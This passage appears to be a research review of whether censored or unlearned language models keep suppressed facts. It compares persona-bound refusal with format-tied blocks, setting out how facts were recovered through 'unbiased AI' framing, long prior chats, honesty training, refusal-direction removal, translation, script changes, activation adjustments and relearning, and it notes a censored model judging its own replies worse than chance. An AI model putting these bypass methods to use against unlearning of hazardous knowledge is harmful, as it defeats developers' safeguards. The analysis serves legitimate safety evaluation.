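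Writing as the user made both models less informative. Cywiński and colleagues had found that this method worked well for two of the three secrets they planted, but that it was highly sensitive to the surrounding prompt. The smaller Qwen model tended to stop after a few words, and 60.9 per cent of the facts did not come up in any of its ten attempts. The larger model usually finished the user's message and then wrote a reply, which was almost always still censored.

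The failure may have a simpler explanation. People who ask an AI about the relatives of the dissident Liu Xiaobo usually don't know the answer. In one of the published completions, the user complains of having no easy access to sources outside China and asks for details. A model that portrays such a person accurately will portray someone who lacks the facts, just as an accurate portrayal of Darwin would show him knowing nothing about DNA. The result is therefore only weak evidence against persona-bound refusal.

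Several other conditions kept the Assistant as the speaker and still recovered many of the facts. In one, the context contained 16 earlier exchanges in which the model correctly answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The larger model then stated as many facts as it did when writing as the unbiased AI. On the development questions, its honesty also rose notably when the earlier exchanges were random chat unrelated to truthfulness, so the team attributes most of the effect to filling the context with previous conversation. The benefit peaked at 16 exchanges and was smaller at 32.

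Removing the direction that controls refusals reduced outright refusals to below 1 per cent of answers in both models. But in the smaller model, the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact rose from 45 to 58 per cent, so that model's censorship evidently consists of more than refusing.

Some of the missing facts may not have been in the models. The larger model's published answers about Liu Xiaobo's family sometimes correctly give his wife's name as Liu Xia and sometimes give it as Zhang Lili or Zhu Yu.

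### Why the honesty training cannot have supplied the facts

The largest change in the table is the smaller model's rise from 26.5 to 73.2 per cent of the facts after training on general honesty. The team adapted the conversations Dietz and colleagues made for split personality training so that the Assistant itself, rather than a second character, truthfully tells the user whether its last reply was fully honest. None of the conversations concern the 12 censored subjects; one, for example, is about getting the minimum score in an English test.

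Training on a conversation about an English test can't teach a model that Li Hongzhi left China in 1996. Guessing doesn't explain the extra facts either, because most guesses about dates, names and places would be wrong, and the share of facts the model contradicted fell by more than half. The extra facts must therefore have been in the weights already, so they had not been removed. They probably didn't come indirectly from a Western model, because the honesty data generally worked better when the team regenerated it with the censored Qwen models than in its original form, written by Claude.

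The result is weaker evidence about the type of suppression. The speaker was still the Assistant and the format was still a chat, so the training must have changed either the Assistant's habits or a block that applied to every persona. Training on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and replies with no particular emphasis on honesty, also made the models more truthful. The benefit disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, rewrote the replies. If the training had simply worn the censorship away, both sets of replies should have helped. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original replies may have led the models to adopt non-Chinese values, which would fit the persona view because it would be a change in the Assistant's character.

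### The same methods on larger models

The team tested three much larger models with the two most effective methods that don't require access to a model's weights. The figures are again the percentage of facts stated over ten answers.

| Model | Plain question | As an "unbiased" AI | With 16 earlier exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
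| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 stated slightly more facts as an Assistant after a long conversation than as a new character, the unbiased AI. Its written reasoning often mentioned that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, as though this made the sensitive one more acceptable. Qwen3.5 did clearly better as the unbiased AI. Both methods therefore transfer, but neither is consistently stronger. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the format, because the unbiased AI appeared only in text without chat markers.

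### Judging an answer that belongs to someone else

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were accurate. In one version, the prompt presented the answer as another model's. In the other, the user asked the Assistant whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of false answers the models flagged and the percentage of true answers they did not flag, so random judgments score 50. They left out answers that were hard to classify as true or false.

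| Who judged the answer | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (uncensored) | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| The censored model, told another model wrote it | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| The censored model, asked about its own reply | 75.3 | 34.4 |

When an answer appeared to be someone else's, the larger model judged it almost as well as the uncensored model did. The smaller model did less well, but still far better than chance. It did worse than chance when asked about its own replies, reporting faults in 52 per cent of its truthful answers but only 21 per cent of its untruthful ones.

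The Assistant is the speaker in both versions, and it can recognise a false account of facts it doesn't volunteer, at least when it isn't judging itself. This makes it hard to claim that the Assistant can't access the knowledge. But the two prompts differ in wording as well as in whom they credit with the answer, so the wording could explain part of the gap between them.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, controlled for wording in a related experiment. They planted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other runs they made the same request but labeled the same text as a user message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory. A program confirmed that the copied text was identical. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased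 how often the model named and rejected the error.

They then tested whether the label mattered or setting the claim apart from the surrounding text was enough. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, the rate of explicit correction was 16.7 per cent with no new copy of the claim, 33.3 per cent with a copy in plain brackets, 40 per cent with a copy in tags that named no role, and 70 per cent with a copy labelled as system memory. By this count, 23 of the 53 points came from marking the text off and 30 from the label. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added less than 7 points, which was not statistically significant.

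Each rate rests on only 30 problems. When Chen and colleagues kept the claim in the system's message but replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense tag, the model corrected it less often, so the word itself also had some effect. The models often worked out the right final answer without mentioning the error. The label thus changed what they said more than what they could calculate, which resembles a denial. However, the experiment changed the apparent author of a text the model was reading, whereas persona-bound refusal concerns the character the model is writing. The errors were also in arithmetic and logic, not in censored history.

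### Two readings of the same results

The difficulty is easiest to see in the smaller Qwen model. The table arranges three of its scores by speaker and format.

| Speaker (Qwen3-VL-8B, per cent of facts stated) | Chat | Document without chat markers |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | 26.5 | Not run on the 90 test questions |
| A neutral or unbiased speaker | 26.9 | 60.9 |

Telling the Assistant to be a neutral encyclopedia barely helped, and refusals roughly doubled, from about 18 to 35 per cent of answers. The gain appeared only with both an unbiased speaker and a new format. This favours the view that the format produced the gain. On that view, censorship training applies to text like its training examples, mostly short chats that open with a sensitive question, and weakens when the text looks different. Casademunt and colleagues also lean this way, saying that some of their most successful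 methods seem to impair a model's ability to hide information rather than directly encourage honesty.

A supporter of the persona view can reply that the encyclopedia was never a new speaker, because the roles that Danilov and colleagues assigned within a chat kept many of the Assistant's features. Testing the missing condition, an Assistant in a plain document, would help. If that Assistant also stated about 60 per cent of the facts, the new speaker would have contributed nothing. A score near 27 per cent would mean that the format alone had contributed nothing.

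Before the main test, the team tried three documents without chat markers on its ten development questions. In one, an author demonstrated how he writes the part of an AI Assistant. In another, the answers came from Claude, and the third featured an unbiased AI. The team used the third for both Qwen models because it had performed best, which suggests that the speaker matters even without chat markers. But ten questions are few, the documents also differed in length, and only the chosen one criticised a censored reply.

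The Assistant also recovered answers in the conditions that kept it in place, so a new speaker isn't necessary for recovery. The persona view can explain this too if 16 truthful answers turn the Assistant into a more truthful character, much as Marks and colleagues explain the effect of a cooperative opening. But if every recovery by the Assistant is taken to show that it has become someone else, no result could count against the view. For Qwen3-32B, a longer chat did as well as a new speaker in a new format, so a block that depends on the context is the simpler explanation. The persona view is more plausible for the smaller model, where the unbiased AI stated 11 points more than the Assistant did with examples.

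### Experiments that change the format in pieces

Researchers who were not studying personas have varied the format while the Assistant went on speaking. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, to find out why a model that refuses to answer openly may still choose an option in a multiple-choice test. Llama 3.1 8B shows an internal signal that goes with refusing. When the prompt demanded only the letter of an answer, this signal collapsed and the model committed itself to a letter. It made no difference whether the demand stood in the background instructions or in the user's message. A sentence that merely presented the item as multiple choice had no such effect. So a requirement about the form of the reply can lift a refusal with no change of character. (The study limits its causal claim to Llama, because Qwen3-8B responded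 differently when the researchers disabled parts of the network.)

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed parts of the chat format step by step while leaving harmful requests unchanged. It compared models that had learned by imitating another model with the versions they started from. No single part of the format fully explained why the imitating models were less safe. Removing the speaker labels affected some models differently from others, so a tester can't assume that the labels' effect in one model will be the same in another.

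Format also accounts for much of the difference between a role-played persona and a character in a story. Danilov and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of the features found only in stories did not stay active when Gemma continued a given opening instead of starting a story on request. Those features were therefore connected with beginning a story, and may have nothing to do with who is speaking in it. If a story character reveals a fact more freely than a role-played janitor, the reason may be that the character is less like the Assistant, or that the model has switched to storytelling.

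Conversation length is also hard to separate from the speaker. The same team describes a mode, marked by certain features, in which a model writes from inside a character or scene instead of as a detached Assistant. Even without an assigned role, Gemma sometimes entered this mode as soon as a user expressed strong emotion, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. A long conversation could therefore change the speaker even if nobody asked for a new character.

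### An experiment that would separate the two

No published study appears to have varied only the speaker while testing knowledge that the Assistant denies or falsifies. The censored Qwen models would suit such an experiment. A tester could start with facts that the smaller model contradicts or omits when asked plainly but states after honesty training, since its weights must already contain them. The tester would then ask the model without honesty training the same questions, using different speakers, such as an Assistant, a historian and an AI described as unbiased, and presenting each speaker in both a chat and a plain document. The tester would keep everything else fixed, including the number of tokens before the answer, any earlier exchanges and the opening words of the answer, which would restate the question without adding facts.

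In a chat, the speaker's label is part of the format. If the historian speaks in a turn marked as the Assistant's, the model may treat him as the Assistant playing a role. The tester can replace the label, but an unfamiliar label might disrupt the censorship whatever its wording. A nonsense label, like the tag Chen and colleagues used, would measure that effect. Another useful control is a speaker who has no reason to know the facts, such as a Roman senator. If he also recounts the events of 1989, the model has stopped censoring regardless of who is speaking.

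A historian may also give more facts than an Assistant on any subject. The same speakers should therefore answer questions of similar difficulty on history that nobody censors. This would serve a second purpose, because, as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out, refusal rates alone cannot distinguish a generally cautious model from one with specifically political restrictions. The effect of the speaker is then

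speaker effect = (H_c − A_c) − (H_u − A_u)

where H and A are the percentages of facts stated by the historian and the Assistant, c stands for censored subjects and u for uncensored ones. With invented scores, if the historian states 60 per cent of the censored facts and the Assistant 30, but the historian also leads by 85 to 80 on uncensored ones, the speaker effect is 30 − 5, or 25 points. The tester would calculate it separately for chats and for plain documents.

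| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Informed speakers state far more censored facts than the Assistant in both formats | Persona-bound refusal |
| Every speaker, including the Assistant, states many more in a plain document, with little difference between speakers | Suppression tied to the chat format |
| Speakers differ in plain documents but not in chats | The chat format keeps the Assistant's habits active whatever the role |
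| No speaker or format helps, but a longer context or a supplied opening does | Suppression tied to the start of a short exchange |

The sample would have to be at least as large as that of Casademunt and colleagues. With 90 questions and ten answers to each, the smaller model's scores had standard errors of about 3 points. If the scores are independent, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 4 points, and the speaker effect, which combines four, would have one of about 6. An effect of 25 points would be clear, but one of 5 could easily be chance. Comparing the speakers question by question should reduce the error. Small tests are much less reliable. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which compared political refusals across models, warns that a single changed reply moves the result by 12.5 points when there are only eight prompts.

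## What other languages and rephrased questions recover

A tester can keep the Assistant persona and change only the question, by translating or rewording it. If the Assistant denies a fact in English but states it in Russian, it has revealed the fact without being asked to adopt another persona. A refusal that came purely from the Assistant's character should persist across languages, as a discreet person's discretion would, but a block that training attached to particular words or sentences may not.

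### Why a fact can survive in another language

A multilingual model can use the same stored fact in many languages. In the usual account, its first layers process the words of the question, its middle layers represent the meaning in a form that is similar across languages, and its last layers choose words in the language of the reply. Much of the model's knowledge is therefore shared across languages, but the model retrieves and expresses it in partly different ways in each.

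Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found that a model can retrieve a fact when asked in a language in which it can seldom state that fact. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about TOFU's invented authors in English only, then asked about them in German. The model's German answers scored 11 out of 100 for agreement with the truth, but when it was told to answer the same German questions in English, the score rose by 61 points. The same instruction raised the scores for Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions by 27 to 30 points.

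Each pairing of question language and answer language is a route to a fact. If a developer trains a model to forget the fact using English questions and answers, the forgetting term in the loss covers only the English route. Other routes change only to the extent that they use the same weights in the same way.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to separate the shared part from the language-specific parts. Their method, UNLEARN, finds the directions in a model's weights that matter most for a set of facts and removes them. They applied it to TOFU in English, Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and in Hindi and Chinese spelled in Latin letters. Removing only the directions shared by all the languages made the model fail on the facts in every language, while removing only those specific to one language made it fail in that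 language and hardly changed its answers in the others. This supports the idea of a common store with smaller language-specific parts, and explains how training that affects only one of those parts could leave a fact available in other languages.

### Unlearning one route and testing 174 languages

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues provide the broadest evidence in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which tests 174 combinations of language and script. They trained separate copies of three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on TOFU and a similar collection of texts in each of 27 languages, producing 81 models. They also made a retrained reference for each. They then unlearned the forget set in the language in which each model had learned it, stopping once the model had lost about 95 per cent of what it had gained in that language. Without such a stopping rule, a method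 can seem thorough because it has badly damaged the model.

They measured how much of the knowledge remained with

residual access = (p_unlearned − p_reference) ÷ (p_original − p_reference)

where each p is the average probability that a model gives to the right answer. The formula has the same form as the one for the recovered share, so 0 matches the reference and 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing. The first three columns of figures below show the percentage of access that unlearning removed, and the last shows the percentage left in the worst language.

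| Method tested by Skow and colleagues | Trained route | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 49.2 |
| Gradient difference (gradient ascent plus training on text to keep) | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

Across all the tests, fewer than 20 per cent of the alternative routes were as fully closed as the trained one. By a looser standard, a 90 per cent loss of access, SimNPO closed the route in 30 per cent of the other languages, RMU in 18 per cent and gradient difference in 71 per cent. But gradient difference often overshot. Its average loss of 110.5 per cent put the models below the reference, so they were avoiding the answer rather than lacking it.

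The percentages also don't show that there was sometimes little knowledge to remove. Learning the facts in one language raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 on the trained route, but by only 0.09 on average when both question and answer were in another language. In just over half of those other languages, the model gained enough access to the facts for it to matter much whether it forgot them.

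Unlearning left gaps in widely spoken languages as well as rare ones. For each of 70 models, Skow and colleagues identified the language in which the model kept the most access when both question and answer were in that language. After RMU, this was Russian 27 times and English 10 times. After SimNPO, no language dominated; it was Kannada five times, and North Levantine Arabic and Kamba four times each. Russian and simplified Chinese were among the most frequent for all three methods. A developer who checked only widely spoken languages or only rare ones would miss some gaps.

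A model may not write the right answer even when it gives that answer a high probability, so the team also had nine models write answers. Each model had learned the facts in six languages. After SimNPO training in English alone, 55.3 per cent of the answers still gave the whole fact. Training in the best set of three languages reduced this to 19.6 per cent, and training in all six reduced it to 13.7 per cent. The share of gibberish rose from 3.1 per cent with English alone to 12.9 per cent with three languages and 16.9 per cent with six.

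The choice of languages mattered as well as their number. Skow and colleagues developed a way to choose three languages by comparing how a model represents harmless translated questions. On new sets of TOFU facts, its choices left 7.8 to 27.3 per cent less access in the untrained languages than an average choice did. Even the best set of three, picked in hindsight, left 20 to 46 per cent of the access in the other languages.

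### Denials learned in one language

Xiang and colleagues studied denials more directly by training models to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one of five languages, then trained the denial in each of the five in turn. They repeated the experiment with five different forget sets, each containing two of the invented authors. The table shows how well the models still answered in the language in which they had learned the facts.

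| Facts learned in | Before unlearning | Denial trained in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Training the denial in the language in which the facts were learned almost eliminated correct answers, while training it in another language usually left most of them. English was the main exception. A denial trained on English questions cut the score for facts learned in Turkish from 99 to 44, even though the model could hardly answer those questions in English before this training. The denial apparently affected something that the two languages share. Denials trained in the other four languages did not affect facts learned in Chinese. Xiang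 and colleagues found that transfer was strongest between languages with a common script and family, such as English and German, and training in languages well represented in pre-training tended to transfer further.

They then tested whether the knowledge was still in the model. They took a copy of the original model, made it unlearn different authors, and measured how this changed its activations on English questions. Subtracting the average change from the unlearned model's activations, at a few neighbouring layers, undid much of the unlearning. Qwen regained more than half of its lost score in English, and Gemma 2 9B about 90 per cent. The adjustment came from questions about other people, so it can't have contained the missing facts. It also restored some answers in other languages, especially Chinese.

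These recoveries required access to the model's internals, so a user could not get them by translating a question. The team also chose the adjustment's strength by its results on the forgotten facts, to estimate the most an attacker could recover. But random adjustments helped much less, and results were similar for gradient ascent and NPO. Suppression therefore explains the results in these models much better than removal does.

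The two findings are compatible if the block has much the same effect whenever it is triggered, but is triggered mainly by questions like those in training. That would explain why one adjustment worked across languages even though training in one language often failed to carry over to the others.

### Where the studies disagree

Lizzo and Heck conclude that most methods fail to remove facts outside the language of training, while SimNPO in the 174-language study removed four-fifths of the access on average. The results differ partly because the teams define success differently. Lizzo and Heck based their pass mark on a statistical comparison, so a method that had removed most of a fact could still fail. In their three main multilingual models, every method except their own UNLEARN also failed when both training and testing were in English, so the change of language can't explain all of the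 failures in Spanish or Hindi. UNLEARN passed in other languages too, though it did less well in Hindi and Chinese, and it did better when trained in English and tested in another language than the reverse.

The teams also disagree about where unlearning acts. Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after training and found that the early and middle layers represented translated questions in much the same way. The clearest changes were in the later layers, where the model prepares its output. The researchers take this as a sign that the shared knowledge survives and only its expression changes, but they warn that similar activations don't prove a model is retrieving a fact.

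If the shared layers do keep the knowledge, the natural remedy is to train those layers. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) introduces a method called MUTE that does this. MUTE finds layers that represent translations of the same text in similar ways and don't group texts by language, then changes only one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 8 to 23 of 32 met these criteria. The researchers first taught the model a set of school chemistry questions in seven languages. They then applied RMU with questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and tested the model in all seven languages.

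The results depended heavily on the layer. Changing layer 30 had no effect, and the model still answered 86 per cent of the English chemistry questions. Changing layer 2 reduced the chemistry score to 2 per cent or less but ruined other knowledge in languages outside the training. In German, the history and law score fell from 58 per cent to 1 per cent. Changing layer 9 reduced the chemistry score to 2 per cent or less in all seven languages and left the German history and law score at 49 per cent.

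This doesn't refute Xiang and colleagues, who let training change the whole network and then looked at where its effects appeared. Effects can appear late even if changing one late layer wouldn't be enough to produce them. The choice of layer also doesn't always matter as much as it did for RMU. When Li and colleagues used SimNPO on an early layer instead, average chemistry scores fell to 0.7 per cent while history and law stayed at 55.3, close to the 58.6 they got from layer 9.

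MUTE also worked less well on Qwen-2.5-7B, which still answered 15.8 per cent of the chemistry questions on average, with individual languages between 11 and 26 per cent. A third model, BLOOM-7b1, fell to zero, but it had little knowledge of the chemistry to begin with, scoring only 17 per cent in English.

Li and colleagues go further and say that MUTE removes knowledge rather than blocking it. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which words are already likely there. In Llama, this reading for the right chemistry answer in English fell from about 29 per cent to 1.5 per cent. But RMU works by scrambling activations, and a scrambled layer would give the same reading whether or not later layers still held the facts. Llama also scored only 2 per cent on the English questions after MUTE. It had answered 12 per cent before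 the team taught it any of them, so returning it to its earlier state should have left it at around 12. MUTE prevented recovery in languages that the training had not covered, but these results can't show whether it removed the knowledge or blocked it more widely.

RMU's strong result in Llama also contrasts with the 174-language study, where RMU transferred worst. MUTE used a layer chosen with other languages in mind and trained in three languages instead of one. Skow and colleagues also stopped when the model reached the level of a reference, and MUTE did not. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

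### Whether a new language brings a new Assistant

A supporter of the persona view could reply that the Assistant who answers in Swahili is not quite the same character as the one who answers in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) provides some support for this. It extends Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis beyond English by translating 30 roles and 50 questions into 30 other languages and calculating a separate axis for each language in Qwen3-32B.

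The axes were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.969. The other languages' similarity to English averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains only part of Swahili's low score, because two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. In general, the less text a language has on the web, the less its Assistant resembled the English one.

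The ordinary Assistant was also closer to the role-playing end of the English axis in the other 30 languages than in English. If a refusal depends on the model being firmly in the Assistant's character, it might be weaker in those languages. Yoo and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice, using harmful requests in nine languages. Pushing the model away from the Assistant made it give harmful help more often, and using the axis of the request's own language instead of the English one raised that rate by another 2.1 percentage points on average, a statistically clear but small difference.

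Chinese had a similarity to English of only 0.621, despite the amount of Chinese text on the web, and was further from the other languages than they were from one another. But the Assistant and the other roles were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that political restrictions may have made the Chinese Assistant more rule-following than the English one. This is speculation, since they had no access to the training data. If they are right, asking one of Casademunt and colleagues' censored models a question in English instead of Chinese could also change how strict the answering character is.

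Still, the Assistants had much in common. In 26 of the 31 languages, the word most strongly associated with the Assistant's direction was "recommendations" or "policies". Refusals may also vary less across languages than the rest of the character. Yoo and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found the directions controlling refusal to be nearly parallel across 14 languages, but also a later one in which the English refusal signal carried over poorly to four African languages. No professional translators checked the roles and questions, and a model graded how well each role was played, so poor translations or poor grading in languages with little text could explain some of the apparent distance.

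If denials were tied to the English Assistant, they should weaken most in the languages whose Assistant is least like it. The languages that resisted unlearning don't fit this pattern very well. After RMU, the most frequent of them was Russian, which has plenty of text on the web. Languages of that kind had an average similarity of 0.846 to English. The comparison is rough because it combines different models, and because Skow and colleagues counted only languages in which the model had gained a fair amount of access, which would exclude many rare ones. A proper test would measure the Assistant's representation and the strength of the denial in the same model.

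### The same language in another script

Hindi is usually written in the Devanagari script but can also be spelled in Latin letters, so a question can change form without changing language. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using questions in one script and tested with questions in both, keeping the answers in Devanagari. In one example, they trained with Latin-letter questions. The probability of the right answer to a question about an author's genre fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari.

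The pattern held in both directions across 16 training runs with two families of models. The right answer's probability fell further in the trained script than in the other one, by a factor of roughly 400 for SimNPO and nearly 4,000 for RMU. Lizzo and Heck found a milder version of the same effect, with forgetting carrying over better from English to Hindi in Latin letters than to Hindi in Devanagari.

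This is better evidence on the persona question than any translation, because the two questions would sound the same read aloud and the answers are in the same language and script. There is little reason to think the Assistant would be a different character in one case. The fact can also hardly have been removed if the model gives it a probability of 0.955. In that example, the training had taught the model to avoid the answer after a particular string of characters.

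### Rewording a question in English

Translating a question changes its wording more than ordinary rephrasing does. RWKU (2024), an early benchmark for unlearning facts about well-known people, combined several kinds of change, including role play and translation. Later studies have examined particular kinds of wording more closely.

Skow and colleagues had a model rewrite TOFU's English questions using a standard classification of 25 types of paraphrase. For each pair of types, they recorded which wording gave the right answer a higher probability. Questions with an added or changed modal verb, such as "can" or "might", won 67.6 per cent of these comparisons after unlearning with SimNPO, but they had won 77.7 per cent before, so they were probably just easier questions. A type that wins more often after unlearning than before is better evidence of a gap in the block. The win rate rose from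 54.5 to 58.8 per cent for rewrites that moved information into a subordinate clause, and from 53.7 to 58.1 for those that changed the type of sentence, for instance from a question to a request. It fell from 53.0 to 45.7 for rewrites that replaced words with synonyms suited to the context. The block seems to have carried over better to new words than to new sentence structures, although these differences are modest and some types covered only a few dozen questions.

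In *The Limits of Obliviate*, Shah and Le (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite 300 prompts about Harry Potter in three persuasive forms: an emotional appeal, a logical argument and an appeal to authority. They gave all 1,200 prompts, including the originals, to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights that had undergone Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method. Three other models judged how much of each reply was correct information about the books. That share was 14.8 per cent for the original prompts and 24.5 per cent for the appeals to authority. Persuasion increased recall by 128 per cent in the smallest model but only 15 per cent in the largest. This is weak evidence that size itself protects a model, because the study covered only four models, from different families.

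Eldan and Russinovich's method doesn't train a model to withhold anything from users, so the appeal to authority had no particular reluctance to overcome. This counts against reading the result as an Assistant giving in to pressure, though that reading would fit the persona view.

A simpler explanation is that the rewritten prompts contained more clues. Shah and Le built a map of 1,296 characters, places, objects and events in the books, linked by how often they appeared in the same chapters. They scored each prompt by how closely the items it mentioned were connected. The appeals to authority scored 9.3 times as high as the plain prompts on the measure that best predicted recall. The map was the same for every prompt, so the score could change only if the rewriting changed which items the prompt mentioned. A prompt that names several closely related characters makes it easier to guess the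 rest. Giving the same 1,200 prompts to a reference model would help measure how much of the gain came from stored knowledge.

Indirect questions can avoid this problem when their clues don't contain or imply the answer. The facts Peleg and colleagues recovered from their RMU model in the Challenger test are therefore much stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than the gains from persuasion. They recovered these facts without changing the speaker or chat format.

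### Which explanation fits each kind of recovery

Removal explains few of these results. It may have happened for some facts and some routes, since an average of 82 per cent removed could include facts that are entirely gone. But a model that has lost a fact can't regain it when the question is written in another script or when a researcher subtracts an adjustment calculated from other people's biographies. Guessing doesn't explain the results either where access remained well above the level of the retrained reference, as it often did after RMU.

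Persona-bound refusal explains the results no better if it means that the speaker alone decides whether the fact comes out. In the language and script tests, nobody asked the model to play another character, yet the same fact could be blocked in one language or script and available in another. A supporter could say that the Assistant habitually withholds certain subjects and fails to recognise them in Devanagari. That is possible, particularly for models trained to say "I don't know", because this training targets how the Assistant replies. But in that case, the difference depends on how the question looks rather than on the Assistant's character.

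The best explanation for most of the recoveries is a block that depends on the form of the question or answer and only partly extends to forms not used in training. This fits RMU's trouble with indirect questions and the two Hindi scripts, as well as the Taboo models, where asking for the secret word in another language helped get around a block on one English word. MUTE suggests that training can extend the block to languages it never used, but doesn't establish whether any knowledge was removed from the weights.

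The studies of languages and scripts did not vary the speaker, so a block tied to English questions might keep only the Assistant from answering, or it might also affect other characters, such as a smuggler in an English story. Gradient difference and RMU seem more likely to affect other characters too, since neither method needs an Assistant in its training text. Models that learned to say "I don't know" could deny the knowledge only when the Assistant is speaking and the question resembles the ones they were trained on.

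## Whether light retraining brings the knowledge back

A model that denies a fact in English but then gives it in Russian must have held the fact. If it doesn't give the fact in any language or as any character, it may have lost the fact, or the tester may not have found a question that elicits it. Replies alone can't settle this, because the model would stay silent whether the fact was removed or only suppressed. Researchers can test whether the fact is still in the weights by training the model a little more. This can undo a habit of withholding, whether in the Assistant alone or in every character, but it can't restore a fact that is missing from both the weights and the new training text.

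In a relearning test, the tester briefly retrains the model to see whether lost knowledge returns faster than the model could have learned it from scratch. The result is most informative when the retraining text omits the facts the tester will ask about.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948, which is correct, or from 1949. If training has truly removed the answer, the weights should look the same, apart from chance, as they would have if the right answer had been 1949. In symbols,

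I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

To approximate this, they collected facts that give no clues to one another. Knowing when Juan Carlos became King of Spain, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. They randomly divided the facts into five groups of 157, made the model unlearn all five, then retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. The retraining encourages the model to answer such questions again. If unlearning had put the same block on all five groups, removing it from four should also remove it from the fifth. If unlearning had removed the facts, the score on the fifth group should stay near chance, because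 the other four neither contain nor imply its answers.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. Three came from pre-training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the general test MMLU sorted into categories with little in common, and 785 WMDP questions left after strict filtering for overlap. The fourth was the birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model. They used plain sentences to make the model unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it. For unlearning, they tried gradient difference, RMU and training on sentences that state wrong answers, and set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep.

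They measured the outcome with

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining

For the facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with each of the three methods, so most of the knowledge had still been in the weights. The rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scored a hypothetical 70 per cent, a model that guessed on every four-choice question would have a recovery rate of 36 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 62 per cent, which keeps 81 per cent of the original's lead over chance.

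The invented birthdays gave a different result. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but after the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger originally reported that these facts came back too. A conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and they found that some names in the dataset appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they fixed this, most of the recovery disappeared. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the study, concludes that unlearning may look more reliable than it is when tested on facts the model learned late, as in TOFU, though it notes that the evidence comes from a single dataset.

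Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 per cent right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 32 per cent on these birthdays and was 72 per cent on the ones meant to be kept. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 92 per cent. The test can therefore find facts even when a model withholds some people's birthdays and gives others'. It could still miss them if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network, so failing to recover facts is good evidence, but not proof, that they were removed.

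### Retraining on other subjects and on public text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary refusal training on Zephyr 7B. The refusal training used direct preference optimization to teach the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. They tested each version on the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP and took the most probable of the four letters as its answer, so they could score a model even if it would have refused. The retain set in the last row contains general biology and none of the hazardous material.

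| Łucki and colleagues' models (per cent correct; chance is 25) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
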